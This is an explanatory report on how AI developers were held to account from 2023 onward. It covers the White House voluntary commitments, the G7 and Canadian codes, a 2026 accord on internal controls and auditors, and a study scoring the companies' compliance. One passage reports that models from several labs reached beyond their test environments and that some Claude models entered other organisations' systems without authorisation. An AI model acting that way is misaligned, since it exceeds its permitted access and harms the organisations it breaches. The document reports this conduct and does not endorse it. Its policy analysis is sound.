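# How AI companies began to be held to account in 2023: voluntary commitments, outside scrutiny and the evidence on both

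## What accountability means and what AI companies answered to in early 2023

AI accountability concerns how companies that develop artificial intelligence answer to other people for what they build. It became a pressing policy issue in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. Most of the attention fell on frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable at a given time, which only a handful of companies could afford to build. Governments turned early to voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law requires a company to make or keep. Over the same period, companies came under more external scrutiny, meaning examination by people they do not control, such as regulators, legislators, auditors and researchers. Laws written for these models came later.

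### A definition and four questions

The word "accountability" can cover almost anything good. Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, complained in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that it had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He was writing about European Union officials and wanted a definition narrow enough to check whether a given official was subject to accountability. He defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist, can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

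Scholars had disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Bovens thought it should, because the possibility of a sanction distinguishes being held to account from merely handing over information. The consequence can be as mild as bad publicity, and someone other than the forum can impose it, as when an ombudsman exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. Transparency alone is not enough, since a company can publish a document that nobody has the job of examining. Consultation is not enough either, because it concerns future policy, whereas an account concerns past conduct.

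Voluntary promises don't fit neatly into Bovens's definition of accountability. He accepted that an actor can impose the obligation on itself, as with a voluntary audit, but the actor must still feel obliged to come forward and can't be free to give whatever account it likes. A company's promise should therefore be judged by whether anything makes the company feel bound by it after the announcement.

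The definition also has to be extended somewhat to cover private firms. Bovens wanted accountability partly because voters delegate power to officials and need a way to control its use, but voters delegated no power to OpenAI. He also argued that accountability restrains concentrations of power and forces organisations to learn from their mistakes, and these reasons apply more easily to firms. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which applies Bovens's definition to automated systems, adds that people who have suffered harm, or their representatives, deserve a place in the forum that does the judging.

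Bovens did not list the standard of judgement as a separate element. Later work on AI does. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, has five elements (actor, forum, standards, process and implications) and treats accountability as absent if any of them is missing. With the AI company as the actor, that leaves four questions to ask of any mechanism:

- What standard applies?
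- What information comes out?
- Who judges?
- What consequence follows a failure?

Financial reporting by companies listed on a US stock exchange is a fairly complete example of accountability. The standard is generally accepted accounting principles, a set of rules the company did not write and cannot change. The company must file an annual report with a balance sheet and statements of income and cash flow by a fixed deadline, however the year went. An outside auditor tests the company's records against the rules and signs an opinion. This is an external audit, a check against a stated standard by a separate organisation. Shareholders and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, can also question the filing. If the figures turn out to be false, the company may have to restate them, the regulator can seek penalties, investors can sue, and executives who knowingly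 certified them can go to prison.

All four parts are necessary. For example, a company that could choose its own definition of profit would pass every audit. Even all four together don't guarantee honesty, since the company pays its auditor and some auditors have missed large frauds. But when such a fraud is discovered, everyone can at least say which rule the company broke and who should have noticed.

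### How a company builds a frontier model, and where outsiders could check it

To build a model, a developer gathers vast amounts of text, code and images and runs a training program on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The program adjusts billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the model predicts its training data well. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and some laws use it as a threshold because a developer can estimate it in advance. The company then trains the model further to follow instructions and decline certain requests. It also tests the model, partly through red-teaming, in which testers try to make it behave harmfully or fail. The company then releases the model, either as a service running on computers it controls or by publishing the weights for anyone to download.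 It often also publishes a model card or system card, which reports the model's capabilities, limits and safety tests.

Outsiders could step in at almost any of these stages. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) proposed that regulators require registration of models, monitor model development and supercomputer use, and have access to advanced systems to test them before deployment. It also called for incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. A check at any one stage would not be enough, because developers discover some capabilities only during training or well after release. GPT-4 could not act on its own when OpenAI released it, but people quickly adapted it to browse the web and to design and carry out chemistry experiments. If a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot recall them when a later test goes badly.

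### The rules that applied in early 2023

In early 2023, neither the United States nor the European Union had a law written for frontier models. The European Commission had proposed an AI Act in 2021, but legislators were still negotiating it. Developers were still subject to general law. The EU's data protection regulation covered companies' use of personal data, including for training. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission could pursue any firm for unfair or deceptive practices, and an injured person could sue under ordinary liability rules. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) observed in January that AI was already facing more scrutiny from regulators and litigants.

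These laws carried penalties and could be enforced in court, but they set no standard for the models themselves. A regulator could ask whether a company had a lawful basis for processing someone's data, or whether its advertising was honest. No company had to show anyone, before release, that its model would not help a user break into computer systems or make a pathogen.

AI companies had their own principles, such as those Google published in 2018 and the charter OpenAI published the same year. Each company wrote its own standard, chose what information to disclose, judged whether it had met the standard, and could change the text. Google changed its principles in February 2025, dropping its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

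The most detailed guidance came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. Congress had ordered the guidance in a 2020 law, well before the excitement over chatbots, and NIST released it on 26 January 2023. *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers an organisation's policies and lines of responsibility, and applies across the other three. "Map" means working out where a system will operate and whom it might hurt. "Measure" means testing and tracking those risks, and "manage" means deciding which to deal with and how. The framework is for any AI system in any sector, so it applies to a bank's credit-scoring tool as much as to a chatbot.

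The framework is also voluntary, as NIST announced at its release. It mainly addresses the first of the four questions, and only partly, since each organisation decides for itself how much risk to tolerate. Organisations that adopt it don't have to report to anyone, NIST does not check whether they follow it, and companies that ignore it face no consequences. Its value was in giving companies and officials a shared vocabulary and a list of things a careful developer would do.

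NIST has kept revising the framework. In July 2024 it published a supplement on generative AI, which produces text and images. A year later the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, called the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, where SI stands for super intelligence.

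### The pressure of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The company published a system card and described red-teaming by more than fifty outside experts, which was more than the law required. But OpenAI decided what to disclose, and it withheld the model's size, training data and training compute, citing competition and safety.

Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if companies would not agree to one. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, to ensure that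 systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter's longer-term demands included a dedicated regulator, tracking of large computing clusters, liability for harm caused by AI, and a system of auditing and certification. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures, including those of the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, and the chief executive of the AI developer Stability AI.

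The letter drew objections from several sides. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. His objection had some merit, because the institute suggested training compute as a stand-in for a model's power, but OpenAI had not disclosed the figure for GPT-4, so outsiders could not have known exactly where the limit was. Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to stop would solve anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, thought six months was far too short. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-wrote the first paper cited in the letter's footnotes, called the letter sensationalist and said it played up science fiction at the expense of harms already happening.

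No general pause followed the letter. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, but the company may have been keeping to its own schedule rather than responding to the letter. To judge whether outside pressure or a promise worked, one needs to know what the company would have done without it, and companies seldom reveal that.

On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, and President Biden dropped by. According to the White House (2023), officials asked the four to act consistently with the NIST framework and the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The meeting covered openness with policymakers and the public, ways to evaluate and verify the safety of AI systems, and security against attackers. Smithsonian Magazine's *White House Urges A.I. Leaders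 to Consider the Technology’s Risks* quoted Harris on an "ethical, moral and legal" responsibility. The executives committed only to keep engaging with the administration. Fox Business reported in *Tech companies silent on details of AI meeting with Biden, Harris* that all four companies declined to answer its detailed questions. In Bovens's terms this was consultation. The officials had power, but the public heard no account of what the companies had done, and the executives left with no standard to meet.

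On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers named in the centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, as well as Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The centre wanted to make it easier to discuss the most severe risks openly and to show how many experts took them seriously. The statement contains no requests to companies, which probably helps explain why company heads could sign it.

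That was part of what bothered the critics. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied the same day, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, that, judging by history, the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. Gebru objected to hearing warnings about runaway AI from people who had invested billions in building it. Some commentators suspected a public relations exercise, or an attempt to shape regulation in the companies' favour. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, answered that bias, misinformation and cyberattacks were also urgent, and that societies can manage several risks at once.

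The quarrel matters in practice for accountability, because the harm one has in mind largely determines who should be in the forum. Testing whether an AI model can help someone make biological weapons requires security specialists, while a person whom an algorithm has wrongly turned down for a job needs a discrimination lawyer and a regulator who will take the case. The Biden administration heard from both camps separately. In July, Harris met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders to discuss harm and discrimination from AI, according to the White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (2023).

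In an October paper, Bengio, Hinton, the economist and psychologist Daniel Kahneman and 21 others argued that one did not have to choose between addressing present and future risks, because the two often share mechanisms and solutions. This is partly right. Incident reporting, whistleblower protection and liability would help a victim of discrimination as well as a worried security agency. Testing whether a model can copy itself across the internet would not help the victim, and budgets and legislators' time are limited, so some choices remain.

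This paper came closest of the year's appeals to answering all four questions. It noted that medicines, finance and nuclear power had systems of governance and that AI had nothing comparable. It called for safety standards that tighten as a model's capabilities grow, and for national institutions with the expertise and authority to apply them. Developers would be legally liable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. The paper also said governments should be ready to order a pause in developing exceptionally capable future models, or to require companies to get a licence before developing them. It urged companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

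Since laws take time, the paper also urged the major companies to make "if-then" commitments in the meantime, naming the specific safety measures they would take if they found specific dangerous capabilities in their models. A company's published policy of this kind is now usually called a safety framework. The paper called for independent scrutiny of these commitments but did not say who should carry it out or what should happen to a company that broke one.

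The Future of Life Institute later made a stronger demand. In an open letter with more than 50,000 signatories, it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

The main mechanisms that followed the pause letter began on these dates:

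- 31 March 2023: Italy's data protection authority announces an order against ChatGPT.
- 16 May 2023: a US Senate subcommittee questions Altman.
- July 2023: news breaks of a Federal Trade Commission investigation of OpenAI.
- 21 July 2023: seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House.
- 1–2 November 2023: governments and companies discuss model testing at Bletchley Park in England.
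- 1 August 2024: the EU AI Act enters into force.

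## The promises companies made to the White House

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection (a start-up with a chatbot named Pi), Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The commitments gave the seven companies a standard to meet, which Vice President Harris's meeting with four chief executives in May had not done. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, is only a few pages long.

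### The eight commitments of July 2023

Each commitment has a one-sentence headline and a paragraph or so of detail. The room for manoeuvre is usually in the detail.

1. Companies red-team their models, with their own staff and with independent experts, for all "major public releases". They give "significant attention" to weapons (biological, chemical and radiological), hacking, the model's use of tools and physical machines, its ability to copy itself, and societal harms such as discrimination. There is no pass mark. Ee and O’Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, pointed out that nothing explicitly ties the results to the decision to release. Outside experts might also test an early version that further training then changes.

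2. Companies "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. The firm part is a duty to set up or join a forum for shared safety standards. What passes through the forum is up to its members, who engage with governments "as appropriate". Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta joined it in 2024.

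3. Companies protect the weights of unreleased models. Only staff whose jobs require access get it, a detection programme looks for insider threats, and the weights stay in an "appropriately secure environment". This is one of the more concrete promises, although the yardstick is the protection a company already gives its most valuable trade secrets. A company can still publish its weights deliberately, as Meta did with its Llama models.

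4. Companies reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses, through bounties, contests or prizes. Adding AI systems to an existing bug bounty programme is enough. No company has to fix what an outsider reports.

5. Companies develop a way to mark the audio and visual content their systems generate, using a watermark or provenance data (a record of where a file came from), along with a tool for checking it. Text is outside the promise, and so are recognisably artificial voices such as an assistant's default one. The duty to mark content applies only to systems that a company introduces after it has developed its marking method. With no date for finishing the method, a slow company has nothing to mark.

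6. Companies publish a report for every "significant" new public release, covering safety evaluations, limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. They include evaluations of dangerous capabilities only as far as it is "responsible" to disclose them. The exception is sensible, since a full account of how a model helped with a pathogen could itself be dangerous, but the company decides how far it stretches. The report can also come out well after the model.

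7. Companies "prioritize" research on societal risks, including bias and privacy. In the detail they "commit generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research and protecting children. There is no budget or headcount to check this against.

8. Companies support the development of AI for problems such as climate change, early cancer detection and cyber threats, and back education and training. It is hard to see how an AI company could break this one, since it would like to sell systems for most of these uses anyway.

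The preamble is stricter than the commitments that follow it. Under the preamble, companies "have a duty to make sure their products are safe" before releasing them to the public, but none of the eight commitments repeats that duty. They require testing and reporting, so a company could keep all eight and still release a model that its own testers considered dangerous.

### Which models the promises covered

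A scope clause narrows the July text further. Commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The clause lists GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier, so these commitments covered no model on sale that July. The limit applies to red-teaming, weight security, bounties, watermarks and public reports, which are most of the substantive commitments.

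The administration published a second version of the commitments in September 2023, when eight more companies signed. In this version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* compares models with the most advanced model "produced by the company making the commitment".

Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models for businesses, signed in September. If it released a model that was better than any it had built before but weaker than GPT-4, the September clause would commit it to publishing a report on the model, while the July clause would not, because a more powerful model was already on the market. The wording probably changed because of who was signing. Few of the September companies were likely to build the most powerful model in the world, so the July clause would have committed them to very little.

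The word "current" is ambiguous in both versions. If it refers to the day of signing, the July text covers every later model that beats GPT-4, which by 2026 includes many cheap ones. If it refers to the frontier at the time of each release, only models that surpass all existing ones count, and a company that always stays slightly behind the leader never has to report on anything. The list of named models favours the first reading, but not conclusively. Under either reading, the September clause excludes smaller, cheaper versions of a company's best model, however many people use them.

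The September text also adds qualifiers. Companies attend to the listed dangers "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Red-teaming and information sharing must be consistent with privacy law and contractual obligations. The introduction now states that companies' responsibilities depend on their role in developing AI. This is reasonable for a firm that adapts someone else's model, but it also gives companies more grounds to say that a promise did not apply to them.

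### Who signed, and for how long

The eight companies that signed on 12 September 2023 were Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen. The group included frontier developers, a chip designer, a data-labelling firm and several sellers of business software.

The signatories "intend" the commitments to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" come into force. The clause doesn't specify which country's regulations count, or who decides whether the issues are substantially the same. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and a California law on frontier models took effect in January 2026. A company could argue that these laws have replaced its promises, at least in part, or that only a federal law would do so, in which case the 2023 promises still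 stand. The administration that collected the promises left office in January 2025, and the text doesn't make any official responsible for following them up.

### What the 2023 promises amount to as accountability

The 2023 texts supply a rough version of the first of the four parts of accountability, a standard, and some of the second, information. A company with no bounty programme or no public report has plainly fallen short of the standard, but several of the promises are too vague for anyone to break. The reports provide some information, but the company chooses most of the content and the timing. The texts include no monitor, no date for reporting progress and no penalty.

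Outsiders could still press companies to keep their promises. Journalists could embarrass a company that broke them, and researchers later scored the signatories against the text. A broken public promise might also count as deceptive, in which case the Federal Trade Commission could act. Deception would be easier to prove if a company failed to publish a promised report than if it neglected a team it had committed "generally" to empowering.

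One argument for voluntary promises is that they can be agreed quickly. The administration had its text within three months of the May meeting, whereas the EU AI Act took more than three years to get from proposal to entry into force. Promises are also easier to revise than statutes. The White House text describes the evaluation of models as "an open area of scientific inquiry", and in 2023 nobody knew which tests would predict real harm, so a law requiring particular tests might have locked in bad ones. A joint promise can also give each company some assurance that its rivals will take on similar burdens, and Ee and O'Brien thought the government's endorsement might ease fears that sharing safety information would breach antitrust law.

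In the July preamble, the Biden administration described the commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Biden made one of them binding with an executive order in October 2023, which required developers of the largest models to report their red-teaming results to the government. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

However, companies that help negotiate their own obligations will tend to accept what they already do or can do cheaply. OpenAI, for example, had hired outside red-teamers and published a system card for GPT-4 four months before it signed the White House commitments. The commitments also don't address the decisions that most divided the companies, above all when a developer should publish a model's weights, and they apply only to firms that choose to sign.

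A more serious worry is that promises make legislation look less urgent. Ee and O'Brien asked whether the commitments would be a building block for regulation or a blocker to it. Neither answer fits what has happened since very well. Biden's order did build on the commitments, but it lasted only fifteen months. As of September 2026, Congress had still not agreed on a law for frontier models, though it might well have failed to do so even without the companies' promises.

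### The G7 and Canadian codes

The July preamble also contained a plan for an international code of conduct, and the G7 group of large advanced economies published one, the Hiroshima Process code, on 30 October 2023. It lists eleven actions for organisations developing advanced AI. Many of these, such as testing, security, public reporting and marking AI-generated content, resemble the White House commitments. The code goes further by including monitoring for incidents and misuse after release, publishing policies for managing risk, and protecting personal data and intellectual property.

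At first the G7 code had no reporting system either. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, launched one. Companies that take part answer a common questionnaire about how they apply the code, and the OECD publishes the answers, so readers can compare companies' answers to the same question. But taking part is voluntary, and the OECD does not audit the answers or penalise bad ones.

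Canada released its own voluntary code for generative AI on 27 September 2023. It is organised around six outcomes: accountability, safety, fairness and equity, transparency, human oversight and monitoring, and validity and robustness. It sets separate tasks for the developers of a system and the firms that operate it, with more for both when the public can use the system. Developers of public systems, for example, are to use several lines of defence, including third-party audits before release, which the White House text did not require. The government meant the code to apply until Parliament passed an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. That bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, but the code remained in place.

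### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies signed a new set of promises. Chief executives Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sundar Pichai of Google signed for their companies, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Elon Musk signed for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. All the companies except xAI had also signed in 2023. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the original seven, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Zuckerberg reportedly wrote the draft after pitching the idea at a state dinner for the Chinese leader Xi Jinping.

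The accord followed several months of bad news. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, linked the accord's wording on hacking to disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond the test environments meant to contain them. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation.

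The same two-page document goes by two names. According to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using his preferred term for AI. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency ANI, gives the title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The date, signatories and four layers of oversight are the same under both names. Later White House statements use "the Accord", the more useful short name.

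The first layer is internal controls. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model does what its developer intends) during training and after deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack into technical systems or use them in unintended ways. In the second layer, an internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. In the third, an independent external auditor or evaluator makes the same checks. At the top, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all three layers and ensures that the company acts on the findings.

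This is close to how large companies organise their financial controls, with internal checks, an outside auditor and a board committee that hears from both. Financial auditors, though, apply accounting rules set outside the company. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended, so a company with weak controls that work as designed could pass. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop common standards, which might eventually give auditors outside rules to apply.

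Reporters differed on how strong the accord's language was. Mascellino wrote that companies "should" establish the four layers, while ANI wrote that they "must". The difference has no legal effect, because the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. "Should" is still the better fit, since the accord opens with what the signatories "believe" every company is responsible for. It comes closest to a promise at the end, where the companies say they are "committed to doing this" whether or not a law requires it.

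Trump described the accord as "morally binding". Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced any means of enforcing it. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) added that the accord named no auditors. Trump also told reporters that it was very hard for anyone to come in and examine such complex models, but the accord's third layer depends on outsiders doing so.

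### Follow-up and the first deadlines

Unlike the 2023 promises, the accord soon had officials assigned to it. At the signing, Trump suggested a committee of about ten people to oversee the effort, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). This led to a federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It first met officially on 15 October and gave itself 120 days to decide how the government should handle the technology.

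Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run the task force's working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a related system through which companies give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). The task force's leaders warned companies that late notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated". They did not specify what would happen to an offender, and the October meeting did not cover new laws or rules.

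The accord itself contained no dates. On 3 December 2026 the task force met the six companies, and the White House announced some, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported:

| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety-monitoring team | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
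| Say how and when it will introduce technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor as saying that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". It does so modestly, because in January 2027 anyone can ask each of the six companies whether it has hired an auditor, and a company without one will have missed a date it agreed to. The 2023 promises contained no date that could be checked so simply.

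The dates have weaknesses too. Companies hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may begin with little to audit against. The standards are also "internal", so there could be six different sets. The wording on the board committee is softer than the rest. A company only "will aim to" have it meet, according to the White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. As Stan observed, the auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor that the company chooses and pays may not be independent either. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asked who audits the auditors, although her own firm sells such assessments.

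### How the two sets of promises differ

The 2023 commitments mostly cover what a company does for people outside it, such as publishing reports, labeling AI-generated images, paying people who find flaws, and sharing information with rivals and governments, while the 2026 accord deals mainly with who checks whom within the company.

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Company signatories | Seven, later sixteen | Six |
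| Main duties | Testing, security, labelling, public reports, research | Internal controls and three layers of checks on them |
| Harms in view | Weapons, hacking, self-copying, bias, privacy, harm to children | Hacking, biological and chemical threats, unintended access to systems |
| Stage covered | Mainly public release | Training and deployment |
| Information for the public | A report on each significant model in scope | A plan for controls; no duty to publish audits |
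| Who checks | Nobody named | Internal team, hired auditor, board committee |
| Dates | None | Five, which the White House announced two months later |
| Penalty | None | None |

The accord's provisions for checking are clearly better designed than those in the 2023 commitments. The accord names the people who must examine the controls and makes a board member responsible for repairs. It also covers models in training, whereas in 2023 companies promised red-teaming and a report only for public releases. Covering training matters more now that models have caused trouble during testing, before anyone outside the company could use them.

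The accord is a step back on information because the auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own directors. In Bovens's terms, the directors belong to the actor, so the account may never reach an outside forum unless the task force asks for it or the company publishes it. The signatories expect the four layers to give customers and the public "confidence", but the public would have to take the results largely on trust. The four layers do not cover bias, privacy or the labelling of AI-generated content, which concerned many of the people Harris met in July 2023.

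Opinion on the accord divided much as it had over the earlier promises. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a path towards a self-regulation standard but noted that it left other questions unanswered. Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start". Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued to NPR, in remarks quoted by Duball, that only robust legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

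The governments behind the two texts also differed on legislation. Biden's White House wrote that managing AI's risks would "require new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement". The accord says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Trump continued to oppose federal legislation, and Duball described Congress as deadlocked.

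## How companies scored against their White House promises

The 2023 commitments named nobody to check whether companies kept them, so journalists and researchers did the checking. Wang, Huang and colleagues made the most thorough attempt in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They scored all sixteen signatories on what the companies had published about their own conduct and found evidence for slightly more than half of what they looked for.

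### From promises to yes-or-no questions

The White House text rarely specifies how much a company must do to keep a promise, so nobody could score companies against it directly. Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators. Each indicator is a single criterion that a company either meets or doesn't, worded as closely as possible to the original text. They split the promise on bounties into two indicators and the promise on public reports into seven. Scoring sixteen companies on all 30 indicators produced 480 scores.

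The researchers had to interpret even short excerpts. To decide whether a company was "empowering" its trust and safety team, for example, they checked whether it named such a team and whether its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection earned that point.

The researchers counted only evidence from the companies themselves, with a cut-off of 31 December 2024. They read model cards, technical papers, blog posts, bug bounty pages and safety frameworks, then used Perplexity, an AI search engine, to look for anything they had missed on each of the 480 questions. They did not count leaks, press reports or outside analysis. This is fair in that every company controls its own score, but it also means the researchers took companies at their word.

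When an indicator concerned a particular model, the researchers looked at the company's flagship model. This avoided having to decide which models the commitments covered, though some companies could object that the commitments never covered their flagship.

Two of the four researchers independently scored each company on each indicator, giving a source and a quotation for every score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. All four then discussed the other 117 until they agreed on a score for each.

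### The results

The sixteen companies earned 256 of the 480 points, a mean of 53.3%. The median was 50%.

| Company | Signed | Points out of 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 25 | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 24 | 80.0% |
| Google | July 2023 | 23 | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 22 | 73.3% |
| Amazon | July 2023 | 20 | 66.7% |
| Meta | July 2023 | 20 | 66.7% |
| IBM | September 2023 | 16 | 53.3% |
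| Nvidia | September 2023 | 15 | 50.0% |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | 15 | 50.0% |
| Palantir | September 2023 | 14 | 46.7% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 13 | 43.3% |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | 12 | 40.0% |
| Adobe | September 2023 | 11 | 36.7% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 11 | 36.7% |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | 11 | 36.7% |
| Apple | July 2024 | 4 | 13.3% |

Wang and colleagues give the mean score as 54% in the paper's abstract, 53.3% in its body and 52% in the abstract on the conference's web page. The body also lists Palantir and Scale AI at 36.7% each, but the study's full score sheet gives them higher scores, and only those produce a mean of 53.3%.

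OpenAI lost five points. It lost three because the researchers found no evidence of a programme to detect insider threats, an empowered trust and safety team, or an initiative covering everything the commitments list about helping citizens understand AI. It lost two more, which a more lenient marker might have awarded, because the system card for its o1 model discussed safety problems but did not fully describe the model's limitations, and because its usage policies listed forbidden uses but not appropriate ones.

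Apple's score needs a caveat because the company signed a year after the first group and had about five months before the cut-off, whereas every other company had at least fifteen.

### Early signatories and the Frontier Model Forum

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspected that the commitments fit the first group's business practices better, which would make sense, since the White House negotiated the text with that group. The first group's two extra months of preparation can hardly explain such a large gap.

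The researchers found an even wider gap between members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and the other companies. The forum's six members had the six highest scores, averaging 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%.

These two gaps are almost the same finding, because the Forum's six members are the July signatories except Inflection. Inflection signed early, stayed outside the Forum and scored 36.7%, below the September average. This is at most weak evidence that membership matters more than an early signature, because Inflection is only one company. It is also an unusual case, since Microsoft had hired two of its founders and most of its staff in March 2024.

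Membership in the Forum may help a company keep its promises. The Forum lets members privately share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to defeat safeguards. It also consults them on technical reports, which it writes partly to help companies comply with voluntary commitments. But the members include some of the world's richest companies and most of the leading model developers of 2023, and such companies would probably have had more safety staff and published more documents anyway.

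A small part of the gap also comes from how the researchers awarded points. They counted membership as evidence for two indicators, sharing information with other companies and belonging to a forum that shares information on risks, and all six members earned both points. Without those indicators, the gap narrows from about 34 percentage points to about 31.

The researchers gave these points for belonging to a body whose purpose is sharing information. They could not see what the members told one another, or how often. The Forum belongs to the companies, so it isn't a forum in Bovens's sense.

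### Which promises had the most evidence behind them

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reports on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Bounties for outsiders who find flaws | 2 | 34% |
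| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% (23% with Palantir's automatic points) |

The 92% for marking content is misleading because half the companies made no audio or image models, and the researchers automatically gave each of them the full four points. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged about 84%, including Apple, which scored zero. Six of the eight sat on the steering committee of an industry coalition that sets standards for recording where a file came from.

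The average for public reports also makes the companies' reporting look better than it was. All sixteen described what their models could do, which is similar to advertising, and fifteen listed inappropriate uses. Only five reported safety evaluations, and only five reported the results of adversarial testing. Amazon, for example, described its red-teaming methods but not what the testers found.

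On information sharing, every company earned one point by joining the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which NIST set up. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government. Both had signed memoranda that gave the US AI Safety Institute, then the government's testing body, direct access to their models.

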